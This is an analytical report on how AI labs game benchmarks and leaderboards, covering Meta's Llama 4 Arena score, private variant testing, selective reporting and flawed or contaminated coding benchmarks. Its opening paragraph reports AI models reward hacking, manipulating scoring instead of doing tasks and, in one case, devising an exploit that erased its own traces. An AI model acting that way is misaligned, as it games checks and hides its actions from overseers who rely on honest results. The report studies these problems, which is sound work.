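No one at the lab has to intend this. Developers train models to get high scores on tasks, and a model may learn to manipulate the scoring when that is easier than doing the work. This is called reward hacking. In 2025 METR, an independent evaluator, found it in OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On certain tasks where the model could see how METR would score it, reward hacking occurred in up to 100% of attempts. Buntz also mentions a newer case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not solve a task directly and devised an exploit that erased its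 own traces.

Tests can also be wrong without anyone exploiting them. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited. A flawed test may accept a bad solution or reject a good one. If it rejects good ones, a model trained on the expected answer has an advantage over one that solves the problem correctly but differently.

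A pass mark doesn't show whether the model solved the task or took a shortcut. To find out, the operator or the lab has to read the record of what the model did, and an agent's record can run to hundreds of steps per task. A lab may publish an inflated score in good faith if it hasn't read these records, but not if it has found the shortcuts in them.

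## What have AI labs been shown to do?

AI labs and leaderboard operators have admitted some practices, outsiders have documented others from data, and a few remain allegations, including anonymous rumours. Meta's release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025 produced all three kinds of evidence.

### Llama 4

Meta released two open-weights models, Scout and Maverick, on April 5, 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, as Arena was then called. That put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). But the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had "optimized for conversationality" and had not released. Meta mentioned the experimental version in the announcement, but many readers missed it.

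Three days later Arena responded, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that they contained long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The experimental version dropped from second to fifth when Arena adjusted for style. The downloadable version of Maverick ranked 32nd a week after its release.

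The 30-place fall makes the released model look worse than it was. Arena scores were close together, and some widely used Anthropic models ranked below older systems. On a separate index, described on Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, the released version ranked 15th of 101 models when it came out. Some of the poor early results also weren't Meta's fault. Artificial Analysis raised Scout's score from 36 to 43 after starting to accept multiple-choice answers worded as "The best answer is A".

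Meta has admitted that it advertised the score of a model nobody could download. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Advertising the score did not explicitly break Arena's rules, and Meta's disclosure weakens the charge of deception. But the score was useless to a developer choosing a model, and one independent researcher who had been impressed by the model's second-place ranking called the score "completely worthless to me".

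A more serious but unproven accusation came from an anonymous author who claimed to be resigning from Meta. The author wrote that managers had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the last stage of training, according to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, replied that "we would never do that" and blamed uneven results on services that had not yet set up the models properly. Setup problems could explain bad answers elsewhere, but not the use of a different model on Arena.

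In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*. LeCun was senior enough to hear what had happened, but he was not describing his own work. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving to start a company based on a different approach. His remark fits what Meta had disclosed about Arena. It also suggests that Meta switched models on other benchmarks, which outsiders have not documented. Nothing in his reported remarks supports the claim about test sets.

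LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Arena responded much more mildly, adding the released model to the leaderboard and tightening its policy.

### Private tests and unequal access

Later in April 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere, published *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of two million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. To find unreleased models, they collected another 5,800 comparisons in early 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them.

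The researchers used this method to attribute 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's image leaderboard. These counts are approximate, because a model can be wrong about who made it. The researchers may also have undercounted labs that were testing less at the time, because they collected their data just before a big Meta release. Private testing was common in any case. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported over 300 pre-release tests and about 400 public models.

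Labs also received unequal amounts of data from Arena's users, because a lab that serves its own model sees every request the model receives there, and Arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the start-up Reka never got above 3.3%. The researchers estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weights models combined.

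Old requests are useful because users repeat some of them. Of the requests Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. To estimate how much such data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training data that came from Arena.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
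|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, and another AI model judges the answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard but didn't improve its MMLU score, which the researchers took as a sign of overfitting, or learning the test at the expense of wider ability. That conclusion goes a little too far, because a model could become much better at answering ordinary requests without learning any more facts, and a multiple-choice test wouldn't measure that improvement. The experiment is good evidence that a lab could gain from Arena data, but it doesn't show that any lab trained on it to climb the leaderboard.

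The researchers disclosed that they had an interest in the outcome. Cohere competes on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show Cohere's model less often than its rivals' models.

### How much is the best of 27 worth?

Suppose a lab tests $n$ variants that are all equally good, with a true score of $\theta$. Each measured score differs from $\theta$ by chance, with a standard error of $s$. If the lab publishes only the highest, the expected result is

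$$E[\text{best score}] = \theta + m_n s$$

where $m_n$ is about 1.5 for 10 variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With 1,000 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents, $s$ is about 11 Arena points. The best of 10 would therefore score about 17 points too high, and the best of 27 about 22. Most of the benefit comes from the first few variants.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model on Arena's live leaderboard without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models between them, so a lab that published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Luck alone would seldom produce a gap that wide, so Arena's voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

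If a lab picks a variant because of a lucky score, that score will fall as new users vote, but a variant that voters prefer will keep its advantage with them. For example, if a variant's first 1,000 votes put its score 22 points too high, 2,000 new votes would cut the excess to about seven points. Discarding the first 1,000 votes would remove it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also includes a simulation with much larger gains, but its figures are inconsistent. The gain is about 100 points with 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points with 20 in another. At 1,000 votes per variant, chance in the voting can't produce either figure. A 100-point gain from 10 variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, six times the sampling error, so most of that gain would come from real differences between the variants.

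### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of the findings in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Criticism | Arena's reply | How well the reply holds up |
|---|---|---|
| An unstated policy let favoured labs test privately | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any lab could test as many variants as capacity allowed | Partly. Cohere itself had nine pre-release tests in 2025, but Arena agreed to state the permission for multiple variants explicitly |
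| Testing variants can add 100 points | The simulation used an arbitrary spread; the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades | Well. The formula gives about 14 points for luck alone |
| Identical copies got different scores | The margins of error overlap | True, but a lab could still publish the luckier score |
| Open models received only 8.8% of the data | The figure is 40.9% when open-weights models are included | The two sides counted different things. The study's own figures for both groups add up to 38.6% |
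| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The experiment used ArenaHard, which has no human votes | Well. Nobody has measured the gain on the live leaderboard |
| Big labs' models appear more often | Arena shows the best models more, to give users a better experience | This explains the imbalance, but those labs still get more data |

Singh and colleagues defended ArenaHard by citing its 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But that correlation comes from models in general, and by Goodhart's law it could weaken once a lab trains on Arena data.

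Arena also argued that a good benchmark should help labs find their best model, so large gains from private testing must reflect real improvement. This argument is strong if the lab releases the variant it picked and its customers want what Arena's voters want. Meta did not release the experimental version of Maverick, so the public did not get whatever improvement the voters had seen.

### What Arena now requires

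In the same reply, Arena promised to label a score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the lab had tested more than 10 variants at once. Under its policy, updated on April 30, 2026, Arena labels a score "preliminary" no matter how many variants the lab tested, but requires only "enough" fresh votes to remove the label.

The written promise that an early-release model is identical to the public one directly addresses what Meta did. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The lab must announce that the model will be public within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly stopped showing 205 models while officially listing 47 as retired.

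The policy still lets labs test several variants, withdraw any of them and keep the results private. Singh and colleagues had proposed a fixed limit on the number of variants and a requirement to disclose how many a lab tried, but the policy includes neither. A reader who sees a new model in first place can't tell whether it was the lab's only entry or the best of 27. Fresh votes reduce the effect of this selection on the score, but the lab still gets the conversation data from every variant it tests.

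Another, undated version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still permits multiple variants. It drops a sentence that let labs choose the system prompt for a public model, but doesn't forbid them from choosing it.

Arena's changelog from late April to late October 2026 does not report that any released model differed from the version Arena tested. Arena publishes retirements elsewhere, so the changelog alone can't rule out that one did. The changelog does include some corrections without explanation. In July, for example, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, using only votes from July 1 onwards. A reset like that can follow an ordinary technical change, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic gamed the leaderboards.

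### Which results labs advertise

AI labs choose which benchmarks to include when they announce a model. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted when they released models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks across 139 releases. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

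Labs can easily report their results selectively. Suppose two labs have equally good models and run the same 20 benchmarks, and each model wins ten by chance. Each lab can publish only the ten it won, and both announcements will be accurate. A reader who sees only one announcement will think that lab's model is clearly better.

Baack and colleagues could not see the results that labs left out, so they have not shown that any lab hid a bad score. Labs also have innocent reasons to report different tests. The study includes models for images, audio and video as well as text, and a speech model needs different tests from a coding model. Labs also drop old benchmarks that have become too easy. The study is strong evidence that announcements are a poor way to compare models, but weaker evidence about why labs choose the tests they do.

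Developers fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used to present their own models, and OpenAI accounted for ten of these. A lab may build a test because no existing one measures what its model can do. But it also knows which tasks its model does well, and can choose not to publish a test that its model fails.

Developers also described the same test in different ways, which can make one skill look like several. LiveCodeBench is a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek and Mistral sometimes called it a test of reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

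None of the highlighted benchmarks tested for bias or safety. Labs usually put those results in separate technical documents, which the study excluded. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked 11 releases from April 2025 to March 2026 against its own sample of 56 benchmarks. Eight releases reported some version of MMLU. Three reported a bias benchmark from the sample, and all three gave the accuracy score from BBQ. Labs may stick to a few tests out of habit, since a familiar test lets them compare a new model with their old one.

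### Practising for the test

Training on the test task means training a model on the kind of problem a benchmark contains, without using the benchmark's own questions. In *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt looked for it in more than 50 open models. Among models trained with similar amounts of computing power, those trained after November 2023 scored higher than older ones, by about seven percentage points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

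The researchers then gave every model the same extra practice on each kind of task before scoring it, a protocol called train-before-test or tune-before-test. The newer models' advantage largely disappeared. If the newer models were better in general, they should have stayed ahead, so much of their lead probably came from earlier practice.

This is good evidence of a pattern across models, but it doesn't show what any one lab intended. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider the practice misconduct. A lab that adds mathematics problems to its training data may simply want a model that is good at mathematics. The study covers open models from 2024 and earlier, which are much weaker than today's, so its figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect now.

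Memorised questions are a separate problem. In another 2024 study, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets. Some of the weaker models had probably seen GSM8K questions in training. This could easily have happened by accident, because copies of the questions spread widely online.

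The experimental Maverick is a clearer case of narrow effort, because Meta said it had tuned the model for conversation. The model lost three places when Arena adjusted for style, so some of its appeal came from how it presented its answers, though Meta could argue that users enjoy a chattier assistant.

### Which kinds of gaming have labs used?

| Kind of gaming | Evidence about AI labs | Status |
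|---|---|---|
| False reporting | An anonymous author claimed that Meta managers proposed training on test sets, which would have made its scores misleading | Alleged, and denied by Meta |
| Reclassification | Labs present one benchmark as a test of different skills | Documented, but it doesn't raise a score |
| Choosing who is counted | Meta advertised the score of an unreleased Maverick | Admitted |
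| Selective reporting | Labs test private variants and choose which benchmarks to highlight | Arena confirms the private testing, and outsiders have documented the choice of benchmarks; nobody knows how much any lab gained |
| Narrow effort toward the measure | Meta tuned a model for conversation; newer open models had more practice on test tasks | Admitted by Meta, documented for open models as a group |
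| Pressure on the ranker | Singh and colleagues accused Arena of favouring large labs | Alleged, and denied by Arena; no known threats or lobbying by a lab |

None of this evidence shows that a lab invented a benchmark score, the way Temple's business school invented admissions figures. Nor has anyone documented a lab buying votes on Arena or entering copies of a rival's model to raise its own model's ranking, although simulations suggest that both could work. Inventing scores is riskier when a model is public, because anyone with access to it can rerun the benchmark.

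Other kinds of gaming would be much harder to find. Outsiders discovered the Maverick switch because Meta had named the experimental version, and anyone could download the released version and compare the two. Nobody outside a lab can check a closed model's training data for test questions or count the benchmark results the lab decided not to publish.

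## What should we expect AI labs to do next?

Universities and hospitals gamed rankings when a better rank brought rewards, when they controlled much of what the ranker measured, and when the ranker needed their cooperation. AI labs work under similar conditions. But a company can try an AI model before paying for it, unlike a patient choosing a heart surgeon. This and other differences change what we can predict about labs from the history of universities and hospitals.

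### What labs have in common with universities and hospitals

A high rank appears to bring labs business. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier research in which leaderboard rank correlated with commercial adoption. Ganhotra (2026) writes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that companies use coding benchmarks to decide which tools to buy. Arena also influences funding and publicity, according to TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*. None of these sources separates the effect of rank from the effect of quality. Pope did so for hospitals, but no comparable study of AI models seems to exist.

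Labs can also compete for first place on several lists. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), a theoretical study, models a lab as gaining from each list it tops, such as one limited to open-weights models. The lab may therefore enter a model that cannot lead the overall ranking. Most of this competition is harmless, since a buyer who needs an open model wants to know which open model is best. It also gives more labs a true first place to advertise, so they have less reason to lie about the main list.

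Labs control the inputs at least as fully as colleges did, since they choose the model version, the test settings and often the harness. They can also publish their own scores without saying much about those choices. In the first week of September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. By published scores alone, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best at agentic coding, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was far behind. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, thought the reality was more complicated because labs often reveal little about how they ran their tests.

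Leaderboard operators depend on labs less than U.S. News depended on colleges, because they can pay for access to a released model like any other customer. But they need a lab's help to test a model before release, and some also take labs' money. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena reached $100 million in annualised revenue eight months after it started selling performance analyses to labs and other companies. In October investors valued it at $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). TechCrunch asked Arena's founders how they could stay neutral when companies they rank also back them. The founders argue that nobody can game Arena the way a lab might game a fixed test.

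University rankers have sold services to universities for years, with worrying results. Igor Chirikov, a researcher at Berkeley, studied 28 Russian universities in the QS World University Rankings, whose publisher, QS, also sells universities advertising and consulting. Between 2016 and 2021, those with at least five QS contracts rose by an average of 191 places, while the others rose by 74. The two groups did not differ significantly in the Times Higher Education ranking. Inside Higher Ed reported Chirikov's concern that the consulting business could be influencing the QS ranking. A second study linked buying a ranker's services to later rank, according to The PIE News' *“Reconsider use of global rankings with conflicts of interest”, sector told* (2021).

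Twenty-eight universities is a small sample, and frequent customers may have worked harder on the figures they sent to QS. Rankers say they keep sales separate from rankings. Chirikov suggests that staff who want to keep a client may unconsciously accept doubtful figures, which doesn't require corruption. Arena has less room for such leniency because it computes ranks from votes. But it still decides how often each model appears, which votes to discard and when to recalculate a score, and a financial tie to labs makes decisions that favour them more likely.

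### What is different about AI models

A misleading score is less useful to a company when users can try its product. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, most of them doctoral students, about how they choose language models. Seven relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations, seven relied heavily on their own trials, and seven knew that companies can tailor a model to a fixed benchmark. The study describes leaderboards as "weak priors" for these researchers, meaning a rough way to narrow down which models to try.

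The study's main claim is that all eight interviewees distrusted leaderboards but used them anyway, which its own counts don't fully support. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and only three described using one as a filter. All eight preferred rankings based on human votes to fixed tests, but some were judging a kind of website that the interviewer had just shown them. The study is a useful account of how a few researchers think, but it can't show how common these habits are. Corporate buyers, who may have to justify a purchase to a committee, could well give scores more weight.

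Even if the researchers treat a leaderboard score as weak evidence, it can help a lab by getting its model onto their shortlist. They tended to keep using a model once they found it good enough, so a lab can benefit from a high initial score even if the score later falls. Colleagues who recommended a model to them may also have first found it on a leaderboard.

Outsiders can rerun many tests on a released model, which makes inventing a score much riskier than inventing admissions figures. Arena's users learned within days that Meta had advertised a different Llama 4 model from the one it released, whereas Temple's false data was not exposed for about four years. But these tests catch false scores only if somebody reruns them. On the platform Hugging Face, developers upload scores for their own models. *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the developer VIDRAFT examined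 1,108 results on 44 of the platform's official leaderboards and found none marked as verified. VIDRAFT itself led 11 of those leaderboards, and an unverified score can be accurate. Still, the leaderboards depend on self-reported data, much as U.S. News did.

AI benchmarks go out of use quickly. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026, whereas U.S. News was still scoring class size more than 20 years after Clemson began its climb up the rankings. Short-lived benchmarks favour quick methods, such as choosing a harness that raises the score, over spending years adapting to one benchmark. They also give auditors less time and weaken late penalties, because a lab caught a year after a launch has already had the publicity and may have replaced the model.

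The strongest push toward gaming is that labs can train directly for a measure. Clemson had to rearrange classes and hire teachers, whereas a lab can add practice problems that resemble a benchmark to its next training run. Such problems can also speed up honest improvement. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats training for a benchmark as a form of election rigging. Each dataset in a group of tests is a voter, each model is a candidate, and a lab wins over a voter by training on that dataset. The study calculates how many datasets a lab would have to train on to put its model first.

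### Competition on a shared leaderboard

If every lab competes on the same leaderboard, they may all end up building the same kind of model. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, worked out when this would happen. In their model, each of $N$ labs divides its effort among capabilities such as coding and writing. Lab $i$'s payoff is its average chance of beating a rival, minus the cost of its total effort $x_i$:

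$$u_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\sum_k w_k\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk}) - c(x_i)$$

Here $\theta_{ik}$ is lab $i$'s level on capability $k$, and $w_k$ is the leaderboard's weight on that capability. The function $\sigma$ turns a lead into a probability of winning, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

Labs that turn effort into results in the same way can end up with identical models, while labs with different strengths may specialise. In one example, two labs compete on two equally weighted capabilities, say coding and writing. One lab gets four times as much out of its effort on coding as its rival does, and the rival has the same advantage in writing. Each lab does best by working only on its strength, where it wins two thirds of the comparisons. A little effort on its weaker side would earn only half of what it costs. If the advantage were less than double, both labs would work on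 both capabilities. In another example, two labs with very different strengths still build almost the same model, because both pursue the capability with the larger weight.

Raman and colleagues then looked at Arena ratings for 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026. Some strengths and weaknesses lasted: of 104 pairings of a developer with a capability, 29 were consistently above or consistently below what the developer's overall strength would predict in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was consistently strong at creative writing. But developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. For every additional 10 points a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its new models gained 4.8 points more. Chance could produce some of this, since an unluckily low rating tends to rise next time, but the researchers concluded that noise alone didn't explain it.

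The leading models' scores also moved closer together, with the gap between first and 20th place shrinking by 61% between July 2024 and September 2026. If the models in between were evenly spaced, the same gain in points would now move a model past about two and a half times as many others. The gap may have shrunk partly because the leaderboard lists more models, but the incentive is the same either way, since a small advantage, including one from gaming, now moves a model up more places.

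Users don't all choose the top-ranked model, however. The researchers matched Arena ratings with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the matched traffic, and use became more evenly spread among developers between January 2025 and August 2026. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, but this suggests that a lab can do good business without ranking first.

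The study has two gaps that matter for predicting gaming. It assumes that labs care about their win rate, but a lab that wants first place for the publicity has more reason to game a close contest. It also treats every gain in score as a gain in ability. We can't tell from the Arena data whether a developer caught up by building a better model or by learning what Arena's voters like. Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused the patterns they found. Their formal results require a stable outcome, and other theoretical work finds that current benchmarks may not have one.

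### Why the comparison may mislead

A university changes slowly, so much of its movement in a ranking comes from chance, new formulas or gaming. AI models improve quickly, perhaps by far more than a lab can gain through gaming. If the best models improve by 100 points in a year and gaming adds another 20, the leaderboard exaggerates the progress but still shows that it happened. The known cases of gaming are also an unrepresentative sample.

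Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers who proposed tune-before-test, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", quoted in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He considers them badly flawed but has studied how they drove progress anyway. In 1987 a US defence agency's speech benchmark showed that the most advanced AI methods of the time did no better than simple statistical ones, and the disappointment helped to dry up funding. In 2012 a neural network won decisively on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, and interest in the field returned. Both benchmarks gave researchers important information about which methods worked, and it is hard to think of a college ranking that has done as much for teaching.

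This is a good reason to doubt that gaming makes leaderboards worthless, but it is less reassuring for someone choosing between two models released in the same month. If every lab improves by 100 points, an extra 20 can still decide their order. Trying the models helps with everyday tasks, but a short trial is unlikely to reveal a rare error in a long legal document. The record of universities and hospitals is therefore a better guide to how labs will behave in close contests than to whether AI as a whole is improving.

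### Forecasts to the end of 2028

The probabilities below are this report's own judgement. They cover only what becomes public between now and December 31, 2028, because nobody can score a forecast about gaming that stays hidden. "Leading lab" means OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Mistral.

| Forecast | Probability | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Labs will still advertise different sets of benchmarks | 85% | A repeat of the count by Baack and colleagues for releases in 2028, in which only one developer highlights each of more than half the benchmarks |
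| A leading lab will have a model tested that differs from the one it releases | 35% | Arena or Artificial Analysis states that the difference affected the score |
| A leading lab will be caught inventing a score | 4% | An admission, a court or regulator's finding, or internal documents showing that staff knowingly published a false result |
| A smaller developer will be caught inventing a score | 50% | The same evidence, or a finding by a leaderboard operator |
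| Labs will direct narrow effort at newly rewarded benchmarks | 70% | A published study finds larger gains on a public benchmark after it joins the Artificial Analysis index than on a fresh test of the same skill |
| A leading lab will be shown to have put improper pressure on a ranker | 25% | Documents or a named participant show the lab linking access, payment or investment to better treatment of its models |
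| A leading lab will stop cooperating with a major leaderboard | 15% | The lab or the operator confirms that the lab has refused to cooperate with Arena or Artificial Analysis for at least six months |
| An insider will expose gaming at a leading lab | 45% | A named employee or former employee with first-hand knowledge, or authenticated internal documents, describes it publicly |

The safest prediction is that labs will keep reporting results selectively, because doing so is legal, easy and already common. The 2025 releases that Baack and colleagues counted would have met the test for this prediction. Colleges had a similar choice in 2023 over which faculty figures U.S. News used. Selection on Arena has also continued after a change of rules. Under LMArena's older rules, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, only the lab received the results of its private tests, and Arena still invites companies to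 test codenamed versions of their models before release. Selective reporting should become less likely if large customers start to demand results on a fixed list of benchmarks.

Arena's history gives a rough starting point for differences between tested and released models. Llama 4 is the one clear case in about three and a half years, a rate of 0.29 a year. If such cases arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next 2.1 years is

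$$1 - e^{-0.29 \times 2.1} \approx 46\%$$

One case is very little evidence for estimating a rate, and the stricter rules that Arena (2026) now applies should lower it. But stricter rules can also lead to lying, as when the Shanghai ranking's rule against second affiliations led some researchers to make false statements instead. The nursing homes that brought in extra staff around inspections are another precedent for performing better during a test than afterwards. The probability should rise if an operator reports a mismatch in 2027, and fall if operators routinely retest released models and find none.

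Temple's business school and the University of Illinois law school could report false admissions figures because outsiders could not easily check them. If a leading lab invented a score, competitors and independent evaluators might test it within hours. The lab also has legal ways to make a model look good. The 4% would need to rise if outsiders repeatedly failed to reproduce a lab's results using the settings it had described, especially if the lab kept refusing to release its test records.

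Smaller developers get less scrutiny, and there are many more of them. Suppose 2,000 developers publish scores, one in 500 invents a score, and each offender has a one-in-six chance of being caught. There would be four offenders and about a 52% chance of catching at least one. These inputs are guesses, but they illustrate how a rare offence can still produce a public case. Developers can enter invented scores in Hugging Face's unverified tables, much as institutions could enter false data on U.S. News's unaudited forms. If Hugging Face began to verify most results, developers would have less opportunity to cheat, but the first checks might also expose old cases.

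When rankers changed the rules, institutions usually shifted toward what the new rules rewarded, as nursing homes did when CMS began to penalise days with no registered nurse. In Raman and colleagues' model, giving a capability more weight makes improving it more valuable to every lab. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer open models had more training on benchmark tasks. Two things lower the probability. Someone has to carry out the study, and private questions now make up much of the Artificial Analysis index. The probability should fall below 50% if new models do equally well on public benchmarks and fresh tests throughout 2027.

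The law schools that boycotted U.S. News succeeded in putting pressure on it. A lab could apply pressure through money instead. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that OpenAI advertised its o3 model in late 2024 partly with a result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. Epoch AI later acknowledged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. This shows that a lab can have a close financial relationship with a benchmark's creator without most readers knowing, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems or asked for favourable treatment. Open lobbying over rules is almost certain and would not count towards the forecast. The forecast should rise if an operator turns out to depend on one or two labs for most of its revenue, and fall if operators publish their customers or stop selling to labs.

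Few institutions leave a ranking that matters to their customers. Nearly all the top national universities still sent data to U.S. News after Columbia left. A lab that withdrew might still be ranked, as Yale's law school was, because leaderboard operators can pay for access to its public models. A lab would most likely leave because it disputed a bad score. Withdrawing would become more attractive if labs sold their best models only to selected customers, since operators would then need permission to test them.

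Insiders helped expose five of the eleven well-known university and hospital cases listed earlier, including those at Temple and Clemson. A second-hand remark like Yann LeCun's about Llama 4 wouldn't meet the test. Researchers who move to a competitor may have a motive to talk, but confidentiality agreements and valuable shares give them reasons to stay quiet. The probability would rise with stronger legal protection for AI whistleblowers. It should fall if the people who tested Llama 4 are still silent at the end of 2027, since many of them will probably have left Meta by then.

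## Can tests and ranking rules be designed to resist gaming?

The forecasts above assume that leaderboards will keep roughly their present rules, but operators could change how they test and rank models to make gaming harder or less rewarding. Researchers have worked out several proposals in enough detail to judge them. Each makes at least one of the six kinds of gaming harder, but none addresses all six.

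### Hidden tests and repeated attempts

Even if an operator keeps its test questions secret, each score it reports reveals a little about the answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions, and a contestant who knows nothing submits 400 sheets of random answers. Each sheet scores close to 50%. The contestant reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then combines all 400 sheets by majority vote. The combined sheet would score about 69% on this test and about 50% on any new test.

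*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a defence for machine learning competitions. The operator reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of five points, nearly all the random sheets would get the same score back, so the contestant would learn almost nothing from them. But an honest contestant who improves by two points also sees no change.

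Later work improved the Ladder and found its limits. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) strengthened the guarantee by adding randomness, so that halving the leaderboard's error took just under six times as many questions instead of eight times as many. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) described an attack that works when the test is small, which is a worry for agent benchmarks with only 66 tasks. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the Ladder works well with many submissions but may fail against a contestant with many accounts.

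The Ladder also works only if labs need the operator to score them. When the questions and answers are public, a lab can test itself as often as it likes. Even secret questions may not stay secret, because an operator who tests a closed model usually has to send them to the lab's servers. Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage. The benchmark LiveBench updates its tasks every month using recent material. But the new questions may be harder or easier, so the operator has to retest older models to keep the scores comparable.

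### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows what can happen to a public test that nobody refreshes. Its 500 tasks came from real fixes to open-source software, and the fixes were online for anyone to copy. When OpenAI retired the benchmark in February 2026, it blamed faulty tests and contamination (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

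To check the tests, engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in about 82 of them. One task's tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. The rest of the benchmark probably has fewer flaws, because OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that models often failed. But 82 tasks are 16% of the total. If correct solutions fail on all of them, a model that has never seen the answers can't score much above 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

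To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, and in one case Gemini needed only the task's ID. This proves that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't measure how much that raised their scores. GPT-5.2's results are better evidence of an effect on scores. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned a parameter from the software's later release notes, which the tests required but the task description didn't ask for.

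OpenAI competes on coding benchmarks, so it has a stake in when the industry abandons one. But it gave examples that outsiders can check against the public tasks, which makes its criticism fairly convincing.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. In July 2026, less than five months later, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. The Decoder reported that top scores on its public version had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that Artificial Analysis had already dropped it from its coding index. The 80.3% score is suspiciously high. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, either because the flaws didn't always matter or because the model had information about what the tests required.

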